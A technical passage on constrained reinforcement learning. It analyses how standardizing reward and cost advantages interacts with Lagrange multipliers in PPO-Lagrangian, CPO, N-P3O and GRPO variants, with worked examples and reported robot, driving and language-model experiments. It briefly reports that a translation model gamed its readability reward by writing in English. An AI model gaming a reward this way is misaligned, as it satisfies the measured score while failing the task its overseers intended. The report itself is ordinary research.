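Combining Adam with separate standardization completely removes the effect of the units. The required λ is the same under separate standardization whether the designer measures cost as the number of unsafe steps or as their share of the robot's steps. With raw advantages, λ had to climb to 400 when the designer used the share.

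Gradient steps on log λ do worse in this respect than they did with raw advantages, where a smaller λ offset the larger violation when costs grew. Standardization keeps λ from shrinking, so nothing offsets the larger violation.

The table also shows that the test in which a developer multiplies costs and the limit by 8 can be ambiguous. If w returns to its original value when η is divided by 8, the code may be using either Adam with raw advantages or plain gradient steps with separate standardization. A developer can distinguish the two by checking λ after the first step with η unchanged, since λ is the same as without the rescaling under Adam but eight times larger under plain gradient steps.

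### What the multiplier can absorb

Dividing the reward and cost advantages by different numbers leaves the best constrained policy unchanged, as long as each number is positive and applies to the whole batch. If the cost limit binds, that policy satisfies ∇J_R = λ\*∇J_C.

Under separate standardization, the policy stops moving when

∇J_R/σ_R = λ∇J_C/σ_C, or ∇J_R = (λσ_R/σ_C)∇J_C.

The two conditions agree if λ = λ\*σ_C/σ_R, and this value is allowed because both standard deviations are positive. The dual update stops moving λ when J_C = d, as before. If the limit does not bind, λ is zero in both cases. The argument also works in reverse, so standardization does not create new resting points. The standard deviations depend on the policy, but the program treats them as constants when it computes the gradient, so only their values at the resting point matter.

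This result describes where training can stop, but little of how it gets there. If the robot's λ\* is 0.4, the multiplier it needs under separate standardization falls from 1.2 to 0.12 as the spreads drift from their early to their late values. With η = 0.01 and costs 5 below the limit, λ falls by 0.05 per batch, so the adjustment takes about 22 batches, during which the robot is too cautious. A cap on λ can exclude the value it needs. If λ is fixed, it can't adjust to the drift, so standardization also changes the final policy.

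The argument fails if the denominators differ between states. Suppose the robot passes through two rooms in every episode, each with a shortcut that earns 1 extra unit of reward. The shortcut costs 1 in the first room and 4 in the second, and the limit is 1. The best policy always takes the shortcut in the first room and never in the second, for an extra reward of 1. Any w between 0.25 and 1 gives the right preference in both rooms.

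Now suppose the program standardizes within each room. The shortcut's cost advantage is four times larger in the second room, but so is the spread, so after division the shortcuts look identical. For any λ, the robot favors both or neither. If it starts out with the same habits in both rooms, the most it can do within the limit is to take each shortcut 20% of the time, for a cost of 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1 and an extra reward of only 0.4. No single multiplier can repair this, because w = λσ_R/σ_C now differs from room to room. (GRPO, which standardizes within each group of outputs, has denominators of this kind.)

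### Rare violations

Standardizing the cost has the most effect when violations are rare. Suppose a one-step task has a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the policy violates the rule with probability p. The standard deviation of the cost is then √(p(1 − p)). As with normalized step costs, a violating sample has a standardized cost of √((1 − p)/p), and a safe sample has −√(p/(1 − p)).

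In the next table, the limit is a violation rate of 2.5%, λ\* in the original units is 0.4, and σ_R is 1. The multiplier stays at 0.062, which is the correct value when the violation rate is at the limit.

| Violation rate | Standardized cost of a violation | Standardized cost of a safe sample | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 4.4 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| 2.5% | 6.2 | −0.16 | 0.40 |
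| 1% | 9.9 | −0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | −0.03 | 1.98 |

The penalty is too weak when the policy is over the cost limit and too strong when it is under, which is the opposite of how a constraint should work. The dual update has to correct for this as well as find the right average penalty. A policy that is safe 99.9% of the time faces almost five times the correct penalty until the dual update lowers λ, even though it has most of its cost allowance left.

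Violations also become rarer as p falls, so the expected cost gradient does not grow. If a single weight θ sets the log-odds of a violation, the raw cost gradient is p(1 − p), and dividing by the standard deviation gives √(p(1 − p)). As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the raw gradient shrinks 25-fold and the standardized gradient only fivefold.

Whether this is good or bad depends on the cost limit. Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, consider it a benefit that normalization keeps the cost advantages from vanishing when violations are few. Their limits were all zero, so any remaining violation exceeded them. For a robot allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode, the same pressure to reduce violations lowers reward.

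Batches with very few violations are also noisy. If exactly one of 30,000 samples is a violation, its standardized cost is √29,999, or about 173, even if the violation happened by chance. This problem is more common when standardizing within small minibatches. At a violation rate of 1%, about half of minibatches of 64 independent samples contain no violations.

A batch without violations should produce no penalty, but standardizing its cost advantages amplifies the cost critic's small errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, dividing by 0.001 gives random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and at λ = 1 they count as much as the reward signal. The small constant usually added to the denominator, such as 10⁻⁸, makes the result zero when every cost advantage is exactly zero, but it is far too small to suppress these errors. The noise fades if the cost limit is positive,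 because λ falls after every such batch, but λ can never fall if the limit is zero, because the cost cannot drop below the limit.

The remedy is to divide by σ_C or a constant σ_min, whichever is larger. With σ_min = 0.1, critic errors of 0.001 become 0.01, and no violation in the one-step task can have a standardized cost above 10. For an indicator cost with a permitted rate q, a natural choice for σ_min is the standard deviation at the limit, √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.156 for a limit of 2.5%. Then w stops growing once the policy is safer than the limit requires. In longer tasks the advantages include predictions of future cost, so the designer would have to measure their standard deviation near the limit instead of calculating it. σ_min has the units of cost, so a designer who rescales the costs has to rescale it too.

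Lee and colleagues noticed that a plain cost critic often predicted negative costs when a policy was almost perfectly safe, so they gave it a final softplus layer, log(1 + eˣ), whose output is always positive. On a walking task with limits on joint torque, violations fell from 0.28 to 0.05 per episode, while reward fell only slightly, from 73.12 to 72.83.

### Why CPO needs the original units

CPO, the method of *Constrained Policy Optimization*, uses the cost advantages to predict how far a step will move the cost, as well as to choose a direction. For a new policy π′ close to the current π, the prediction is

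J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π visits and the actions that π′ would take there. CPO looks for the step that gains the most reward while keeping this prediction at or below d and the new policy close to the old one.

The robot's discounted cost is about 5 and the matching limit is 2.5, so CPO must lower the cost by about 2.5. With γ = 0.99, this requires an average cost advantage of −0.025, because −0.025/(1 − γ) = −2.5. If a program divides the cost advantages by σ_C = 0.1 but leaves the violation at 2.5, it will accept a standardized average of −0.025. That is only −0.0025 in the original units, which lowers the cost by 0.25, a tenth of the required reduction. With σ_C = 10, the program would require a reduction of 25, although the total cost is only about 5. The cap on how far the policy may move would probably stop the step before then,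 but the robot would still lose reward unnecessarily.

A Lagrangian method can compensate for such a factor because λ adjusts over many batches. CPO recalculates its trade-off at each step from the measured violation and the cost gradient, so a mismatch in their units affects every step. PCPO, a related method that improves the reward and then projects the policy back toward the constraint, also needs the violation and cost gradient to be in the same units. Its error bound in OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* includes the product of b², where b = max(0, J_C − d) is the excess cost, and a quantity inversely proportional to the square of the cost gradient. This product is unitless only if the excess and the gradient are measured in the same units.

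Centering causes no such difficulty, since it preserves the units and does not change the expected gradient. Full standardization also works if the program converts the violation. Multiplying the condition J_C + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ d by 1 − γ, subtracting and adding μ_C, and dividing by σ_C gives the version that Lee and colleagues use:

[(1 − γ)(J_C − d) + μ_C]/σ_C + E[(A_C − μ_C)/σ_C] ≤ 0.

For the robot, μ_C = 0 and σ_C = 0.1, so the first part is 0.01 × 2.5/0.1 = 0.25. The average standardized advantage must therefore be −0.25, which is −0.025 in the original units, as it should be.

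### What the libraries do

OmniSafe has separate settings for standardizing reward and cost advantages. It subtracts the mean of the reward advantages and divides by their standard deviation plus 10⁻⁸, but it only subtracts the mean from the cost advantages, even though the comments in its code describe the same trick for both. So w is λσ_R, and the units of cost still affect the penalty. A plausible reason for not dividing the cost advantages is that the library also offers CPO and PCPO, which need those units.

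When several copies of the environment run in parallel, OmniSafe combines their data before computing a single mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, so the absorption argument holds.

Centering also does not remove the effect of s_c, the running standard deviation from OmniSafe's cost wrapper, so the penalty changes with s_c when a user turns on both settings.

SafePO's *Safe Policy Optimization* lists similar settings for reward and cost advantages, both on by default. Given OmniSafe's code, an option with "standardized" in its name may not divide the cost by anything. Like OmniSafe, SafePO includes CPO and PCPO. In the sample code in SafePO's documentation, PPO-Lagrangian takes the advantages from its buffer, computes A_R − λA_C and divides by 1 + λ, without standardizing the mixture again.

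Safety Starter Agents, the code OpenAI released with Ray and colleagues' paper, does not normalize observations or rewards, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*. Any correction for reward scale must therefore come later, in the advantages.

Plots of λ from different libraries are therefore hard to compare. If σ_R is 1 and σ_C is 0.3, λ = 1 means w = 1 in OmniSafe and w = 3.3 in a program with full separate standardization. Readers can convert between them if the programs log σ_R and σ_C along with λ.

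### Normalized penalties for legged robots

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct test of dividing cost advantages by their spread. They used Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, or P3O, an earlier method by Shen and colleagues. P3O subtracts

κ × max(0, predicted violation)

from PPO's objective for each constraint. The weight κ is a constant that the designer chooses, and the penalty switches off when the prediction is within the limit.

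Lee and colleagues' version of P3O standardizes the reward advantages but leaves the cost advantages raw, which gives an effective weight of κσ_R. Their variant, N-P3O, standardizes both and converts the violation with the formula above, so the weight becomes κσ_R/σ_C. They argue that κ = 1 then weights reward and cost equally in every task.

In the test task, a simulated four-legged ANYmal C robot had to follow velocity commands on flat ground without any joint moving faster than 6 radians per second. The cost limit was zero. The table gives the results for the two variants and for PPO-Lagrangian, which also used standardized advantages.

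| Method | Setting | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | – | 24.96 | 533.44 |
| P3O | κ = 1 | 25.23 | 61.84 |
| P3O | κ = 10 | 25.19 | 5.16 |
| P3O | κ = 30 | 24.88 | 2.95 |
| P3O | κ = 60 | 24.71 | 1.28 |
| P3O | κ = 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | κ = 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | λ fixed at about 0.20 | 25.05 | 4.42 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | λ fixed at about 0.47 | 1.81 | 0.06 |
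| PPO-Lagrangian | λ rising from about 0.24 | 23.68 | 0.99 |

P3O needed a weight of 120 to nearly match N-P3O with a weight of 1. At those weights, their rewards were equal, and the difference in violations was small compared with the reported spreads of 1.35 for P3O and 0.88 for N-P3O. Standardization mainly saved the search for κ. A constant κ also cannot fully reproduce the behavior of N-P3O, whose effective weight rises as violations become rarer and σ_C shrinks.

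The evidence that κ = 1 is a universal setting is weaker. The N-P3O tuning results include no other value of κ, so they show that this default worked but not how much the choice mattered. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues report that enforcing the constraints made training settle too early on a poor policy. They describe a schedule that raises κ from 0.1 to 0.2 over about 1,700 iterations.

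PPO-Lagrangian remained very sensitive to λ despite the standardization. A fixed λ of about 0.20 gave a good walking policy with a few violations, while one of about 0.47 gave a policy that earned almost no reward. (The λ values in the table assume that the listed settings, such as −0.5, pass through the softplus function that Lee and colleagues used to keep λ positive.) The zero limit probably contributes to this sensitivity. N-P3O's penalty switches off when the predicted violation is gone, but PPO-Lagrangian keeps penalizing, and standardization prevents that penalty from fading as the real violations disappear. Lee and colleagues point out that, with a zero limit, the multiplier also keeps rising if its learning rate is positive.

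FOCOPS, another method with an adjustable penalty, was about as hard to tune. Reducing its penalty parameter from 0.25 to 0.1 raised the reward from 2.63 to 22.65 but also raised violations from 0.03 to 15.82 per episode.

Standardization also doesn't change the gradient of the cost term in a logarithmic barrier, apart from the effects of PPO's clipping. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a term proportional to log(−V), where V is the predicted violation and is negative within the limit. Dividing V by σ_C only subtracts log σ_C from the logarithm, and the program treats log σ_C as a constant. The choice of limit still matters. When Lee and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.05 in their normalized version, the reward fell from 24.67 to 22.19 and violations rose from 1.33 to 1.69.

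In a further test, N-P3O was trained with four definitions of the cost, with κ fixed at 1. All four produced a good walking policy, even though the costs have different units. There were 0.53 violations per episode when the cost indicated whether any joint exceeded the speed limit, 0.54 when it counted the joints over the limit, 0.83 when it was the total excess speed, and 2.77 when it was the squared excess. The excesses were smaller with the squared cost, however. Dividing by a standard deviation equalizes only the scale of the costs, so squaring still gives most of the weight to the worst excesses and little to the slight ones.

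For their experiments on a real robot with wheels on its legs, Lee and colleagues used two cost critics, one for command smoothness and one for the sum of all other costs. Costs that share a critic also share a standard deviation, so their relative sizes still matter. The summed costs were all indicators, so they were already on the same scale.

Later work on robots has used N-P3O both as a method and as a baseline. *CaT* (2024) treats constraint violations as a reason to end an episode, and it beat N-P3O on both tracking reward and torque limits after 2,000 epochs in simulation on flat ground. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) applies the normalized penalty to a walking humanoid but keeps a separate tunable weight κ for each constraint, so standardization did not eliminate the weights.

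*Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) compares N-P3O with ordinary PPO with fixed penalties. N-P3O succeeded in 79.5% of trials, against 64.8% for PPO with a penalty coefficient of 1.0 and 43.4% with 1.5. It used 108.6 joules per second, less than half as much as PPO with the smaller coefficient, but its top ball speed was lower, at 1.05 m/s instead of 1.41. The PPO runs had neither a constraint nor standardized costs, so the improvement could come from either. Lee and colleagues' comparison of P3O and N-P3O isolates the effect of standardization better, because both methods have the same constraint and the same kind of penalty.

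## Normalizing rewards and costs within groups of rollouts

GRPO standardizes within each group of rollouts (complete runs of the policy from the same starting point), so each group has its own denominator. The choice between combining reward and cost before dividing (joint standardization) or after (separate standardization) therefore matters more than in PPO. In PPO, joint standardization over a whole batch keeps the strength of the penalty relative to the reward at λ. In GRPO, joint standardization still does this within each group, but λ may have almost no effect on the penalty's strength across the whole batch.

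### Effective weights in a group

Girgis and colleagues give the reward a weight λ_R and each cost C_k a weight λ_k, using softmax weights that sum to one. The mixture for one rollout is

S = λ_R R − λ_1C_1 − … − λ_KC_K.

Joint standardization, which they call scalarizing rewards, gives the advantage

A = (S − S̄)/σ_S,

where S̄ and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of S in the group. To find how much each signal contributes, let Z_R = (R − R̄)/σ_R be the standardized reward and Z_k the standardized cost k. The deviation of the reward from its mean is then σ_R Z_R, the deviation of cost k is σ_k Z_k, and the advantage becomes

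A = (λ_Rσ_R/σ_S)Z_R − (λ_1σ_1/σ_S)Z_1 − … − (λ_Kσ_K/σ_S)Z_K.

The effective weight on standardized cost k is therefore λ_kσ_k/σ_S. It depends on how much that cost varies in the group and, through σ_S, on all the other weights, spreads and correlations. With a single cost of weight λ and a correlation r between reward and cost,

σ_S² = λ_R²σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2rλ_Rλσ_Rσ_C.

Separate standardization, or scalarizing advantages, uses λ_R Z_R − λ_1Z_1 − … − λ_KZ_K, so the effective weights are the λs themselves.

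The difference is largest when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. Suppose eight rollouts all fail to reach a goal, and two of them step on lava, for a cost of 1. The reward does not vary, so S − S̄ is −λ(C − C̄) and σ_S is λσ_C. Dividing one by the other cancels λ and leaves

A = −(C − C̄)/σ_C.

The mean cost is 0.25 and σ_C is 0.433, so the two lava rollouts get an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. The advantages are the same at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.001. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator barely changes this. With a constant of 0.0001, the penalty still has 98% of its full strength at λ = 0.01.

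The next table compares this group with one in which four of the eight rollouts reach the goal, including one of the two lava rollouts, so reward and cost are uncorrelated. The weights are λ_R = 0.99 and λ = 0.01.

| Group | Weight on Z_R, joint | Weight on Z_C, joint | Weight on Z_R, separate | Weight on Z_C, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of eight reach the goal | 1.00 | 0.0087 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
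| All eight fail | no reward signal | 1.00 | no reward signal | 0.01 |

Under joint standardization, the penalty is 114 times as strong in the second group as in the first, although λ is the same.

Groups with equal rewards are common when the reward is all or nothing. If a policy reaches the goal 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in about 66% of groups, and at a 95% success rate all eight succeed in the same share of groups. Such groups are rare only at intermediate success rates, making up about 0.8% of groups when the policy succeeds half the time.

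The reward's weight, λ_R, cancels in the same way when no rollout in a group breaks a rule. The costs then do not vary, so the reward has full strength however small λ_R is. With groups of 16 and a 95% chance that each rollout complies, 44% of groups contain no violation.

### The direction and size of the gradient

Girgis and colleagues argue that a shared denominator couples the multipliers, so that changing one of them also changes the balance between the reward and the other constraints. Their main theorem calculates how the policy gradient responds to a multiplier. Let N_R and N_k be the gradients of the reward and of cost k, estimated from the group's centered but undivided values. The Lagrangian gradient is D = λ_R N_R − λ_1N_1 − … − λ_KN_K, and joint standardization gives g = D/σ_S. For ordinary multipliers without the softmax, the theorem's formula amounts to

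∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + [Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S²] g.

The first term is the usual response to a larger multiplier. The second comes from the denominator and is the coupling they object to. But it is a multiple of g, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

A small example confirms this. Suppose the reward and two costs are uncorrelated, each has a standard deviation of 1, and all three weights are 1. The effective weights are then all 0.58. Raising the first cost's multiplier to 3 raises its effective weight to 0.90 and lowers those of the reward and the second cost to 0.30 each, so these two remain equal. Within one group, the argument is therefore right only about the overall size of the update, not about the balance between the other signals.

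Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result in *CorrGRPO* for methods that differ only in this denominator. Replacing one shared denominator with another multiplies a group's gradient by a positive number, even with PPO's clipping. They add that this number can differ between groups, which changes how much each group contributes to the batch.

Joint standardization can make the penalty much less sensitive to λ. Suppose half the groups in a batch resemble the first row of the table and half the second. Doubling λ from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the average effective weight on cost from 0.504 to 0.509, less than 1%. Under separate standardization, the same change doubles the weight. With joint standardization, the dual update may keep lowering λ because the policy is well within its limits, but the penalty will barely weaken.

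Separate standardization has a different drawback in that it changes the direction of the gradient within a group. In the original units, the penalty's strength relative to the reward is λσ_R/(λ_Rσ_C), and σ_R and σ_C differ from group to group. A single multiplier cannot compensate for these differences, as the example of the two rooms showed. Girgis and colleagues concede that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, but argue that it gives a more stable learning signal.

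The distortion is modest when the signals are all-or-nothing. In a group of eight rollouts, a nonzero standard deviation must then lie between 0.33 (one rollout differs from the rest) and 0.5 (an even split). The penalty's relative strength can therefore vary by a factor of at most 2.3 between groups in which both signals vary, compared with the 114-fold difference above. Signals that can take any value have no such bounds on their standard deviation. Small groups also limit how much standardizing amplifies rare violations. A single violation among eight rollouts has a standardized cost of 2.6, compared with 9.9 for a violation in a large batch where 1% of samples are violations.

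One way to avoid both problems is to center within each group without dividing, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Another is to center within each group and then divide by one σ_R and one σ_C for the whole batch, which gives all groups the same exchange rate between reward and cost, and λ can absorb that rate. CorrGRPO keeps the centered mixture but divides it by the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between its components. Each component that varies in the group adds 1 to this sum, whatever its scale.

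The next table applies these treatments to the group in which all eight rollouts fail. For the batch-wide division it assumes σ_C = 0.4.

| Treatment | Penalty relative to reward, in original units | Advantage of a lava rollout at λ = 0.01 | At λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint standardization in each group | λ/λ_R | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Separate standardization in each group | λσ_R/(λ_Rσ_C), varies by group | −0.017 | −0.035 |
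| Centering only | λ/λ_R | −0.0075 | −0.015 |
| CorrGRPO | λ/λ_R | −0.0075 | −0.015 |
| Centering, then batch-wide division | λσ_R/(λ_Rσ_C), same in all groups | −0.019 | −0.038 |

CorrGRPO has its own weakness in constrained tasks. If risky rollouts earn the most, the reward and the negated cost are strongly negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.98, the sum is 2 − 1.96 = 0.04, so CorrGRPO divides by the square root, 0.2, and enlarges the advantages fivefold. Its denominator also has no units, so the size of the advantages still depends on the units of the reward. Hu and colleagues tested it only with fixed weights, not with an adaptive multiplier.

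### Experiments with Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a 10 × 10 gridworld. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal within 80 steps. Lava covers 20% of the tiles, and a battery loses 5% of its charge per step unless the agent stays put to recharge. The agent incurs one cost for stepping on lava and another for letting the battery fall below 10%, each with a limit of 0.01. Training ran for 512,000 episodes, in batches of eight groups of eight rollouts, with five random seeds.

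With separate standardization, both cost rates rose toward their limits as the multipliers adjusted, so the agent used the risk it was allowed. With joint standardization, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier than the multipliers, and results varied more between seeds. At about 150,000 episodes, the effective weights of the goal and the lava swapped order. The jointly standardized runs met their constraints, but they were too cautious and earned less reward as a result.

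A second test used fixed weights, which removed the dual update from the comparison. The lava weight ranged over nine values from 0 to 1, and the battery weight was either 0 or 0.1. Under joint standardization, a lava weight of only 0.01 already reduced lava visits almost to their minimum, as expected from the cancellation of λ. Under separate standardization, lava visits fell gradually as the weight increased, and the agent reached the goal more often. Adding the battery penalty increased the separately standardized agent's lava visits for lava weights up to 0.5, but made no difference to the jointly standardized agent.

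The gridworld suits separate standardization unusually well because its single all-or-nothing reward produces many groups in which all rewards are equal. The driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2 is a harder test. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model plans four seconds of driving at a time, and GRPO compares 16 plans for each scene. The reward combines progress along the route with comfort, lane keeping and time to collision. The constraints require 99% of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, 99% to stay on drivable ground and 99% to travel in the correct direction.

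The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for any scene with a serious violation. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car starts slightly off course.

| Method | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | Drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Fixed equal weights, joint | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
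| Fixed equal weights, separate | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.661 | 0.954 |
| Fixed tuned weights, joint | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Fixed tuned weights, separate | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Constrained GRPO, joint | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

Separate standardization scored higher in every pairing. The multipliers mattered more than the order in stage 1, where all four fixed-weight versions ended up worse than the model they started from. In stage 2, with multipliers, joint standardization also finished slightly below the starting model, while separate standardization finished well above it. PPO-Lagrangian scored higher than both in that stage but needed a second 3-billion-parameter network as its critic. The scores are reported without their spread across seeds,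 so the smaller gaps, such as 0.743 against 0.737, may not mean much.

The training curves are consistent with the reverse form of the cancellation. Under joint standardization, the weight on drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, and the weight on the reward fell almost to zero. Yet drivable-area compliance stayed below its target while progress kept rising for much of training. In scenes where all 16 plans obeyed the rules, the reward would have had full strength despite its tiny weight. Under separate standardization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. When collisions became more frequent at about 2,500 steps, the multipliers shifted weight toward the collision constraint.

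The third test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and put constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The required share of correct answers was 75%, 90% and 95% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. The table gives the share of correct answers on the test problems, with the average length in tokens in parentheses.

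| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, joint | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO (separate, without constraints) | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |

With the 7B model, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than separate standardization, but its answers were 28% longer. Joint standardization gave the shortest answers but was much less accurate than separate standardization. A large model often solves a problem in every rollout of a group, so that only the lengths differ. Joint standardization then divides by the spread of the lengths, which gives the length penalty its full effect however small its weight. All the models met their targets on the training problems but fell short on the test problems, so the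 comparison does not show that either method of standardization guarantees a given level of accuracy.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same effect in a setting without constraints. If the reward for a correct answer shrinks slightly with every token, rewards within a group of correct answers differ only slightly, and GRPO enlarges these differences until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong. The paper's remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division also amplifies noise. It gives a lower bound on the gradient's error that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the bound 100-fold, all else equal.

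### Separate standardization with fixed weights

Two methods for combining several rewards standardize each reward separately within groups, but neither has cost limits or multipliers. In *MO-GRPO*, the earlier of the two, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that in a very large group, the correlation between the usual GRPO advantage and one of its rewards is σ_i/σ if the rewards are uncorrelated, where σ_i is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the total reward's. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage mostly follows the second reward. MO-GRPO adds the standardized rewards instead, so their original units don't matter and both correlations become 1/√2, or 0.71.

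The simplest experiment with MO-GRPO had 50 actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Over five seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. However, all three rewards rank the actions in the same order on average, so the experiment involved no trade-offs between them. Dividing each reward by its spread mainly reduced the influence of the noisiest one, which would be harmful if that reward carried information that the others lacked.

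Accuracy and readability conflict in the translation experiments. A model based on Llama, trained with GRPO to translate English into easily readable Japanese, learned to raise its readability score by writing in English. The next table shows how often a separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's.

| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO (centering only) | MO-GRPO |
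|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Centering alone beat GRPO in four of the five cases but never matched MO-GRPO. It keeps the weights from canceling, but a reward with a large spread still dominates one with a small spread.

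Two further tests suggest that normalizing within each group is not essential to MO-GRPO's success. In one, Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output that was not Chinese. The GRPO-trained Llama's share of non-Chinese output fell from 68.7% to 1.2%, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In the other, they divided each reward by a fixed standard deviation measured on older data. This also kept the model from exploiting the readability score, and it performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale for the rewards matters more than normalizing in every group, though fixed values can be unsuitable when the data come from varied domains.

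Equal weights can also nearly stop learning. In an instruction-following test, one reward model tended to favor long answers, and a second reward favored answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed the Qwen model's scores, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the first reward and from 0.42 to 0.44 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals. But two perfectly opposed rewards always cancel after standardization, even if one matters far more. The researchers list equal weighting as a limitation and mention that it could be a problem when safety conflicts with style. A Lagrangian multiplier would prevent the cancellation by giving more weight to whichever constraint the policy violates.

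*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that GRPO gives the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Suppose a group has two rollouts, and each can earn two rewards of 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, although the second rollout then earns twice as much reward. GDPO standardizes each reward before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2. It then standardizes the sums over the whole batch to keep their size stable. Without this step, some of the paper's runs failed to converge.

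In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, GRPO and GDPO both give all three rollouts an advantage of zero when the rewards have equal weights, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would not. Each rollout has a total reward of 1, because the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. GDPO computes a nonzero advantage for each reward, but the two advantages for each rollout are exact opposites and add up to zero. The number of distinct advantages a method can produce also does not measure whether it weighs the rewards correctly.

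Their experiments nevertheless favor GDPO. In a tool-calling task, a 1.5B model had to choose the right software functions and answer in a fixed format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of answers correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Centering without division reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. The correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1, so format was a weak signal without rescaling. GRPO may have learned the format from groups in which all four answers were equally correct, where division gave the format score full strength. If so, the cancellation of weights helped in this task.

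Liu and colleagues tested different weights on length with a 7B model, on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition for high school students, by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length constraint. They attribute this to length being a much easier goal than correctness. The problem particularly affects fixed weights, because a multiplier keeps adjusting until the measured rate reaches its limit.

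Rewarding short answers only when they were correct raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same change, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its answers were overlong.

Later results for GDPO are mixed. Hu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on programming tasks with seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two methods scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the 7B model. CorrGRPO, which keeps the prescribed weights in the numerator, beat the better of the two by 0.8 to 2.6 points at every model size.

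*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes GDPO for concentrating the advantage on a few rollouts. If only one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its standardized reward is 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. The paper proposes a rank-based replacement that compresses such extremes.

A practitioner's report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), is more negative. None of four GDPO variants beat a baseline with a single combined reward, reportedly because normalizing every reward diluted the correctness signal. The evidence is weak, since one variant was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory. But the report's advice to count secondary rewards only when the answer is correct agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for length.

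### Normalizing at each time step

In control tasks with long episodes, a group can also have a separate denominator for each time step. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) call their version A-GRPO in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*. They tested it on a simulated hybrid vehicle that must finish a drive of 3,605 steps with its battery between 54.8% and 55.2% full. This constraint can be checked only at the last step.

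A-GRPO subtracts λ times the final violation from the last reward. For each of 48 parallel rollouts and each time step t, it then adds up all rewards from t to the end. This sum is the return-to-go, G_t, and the advantage is

A_t = (G_t − μ_t)/max(σ_t, φ_t),

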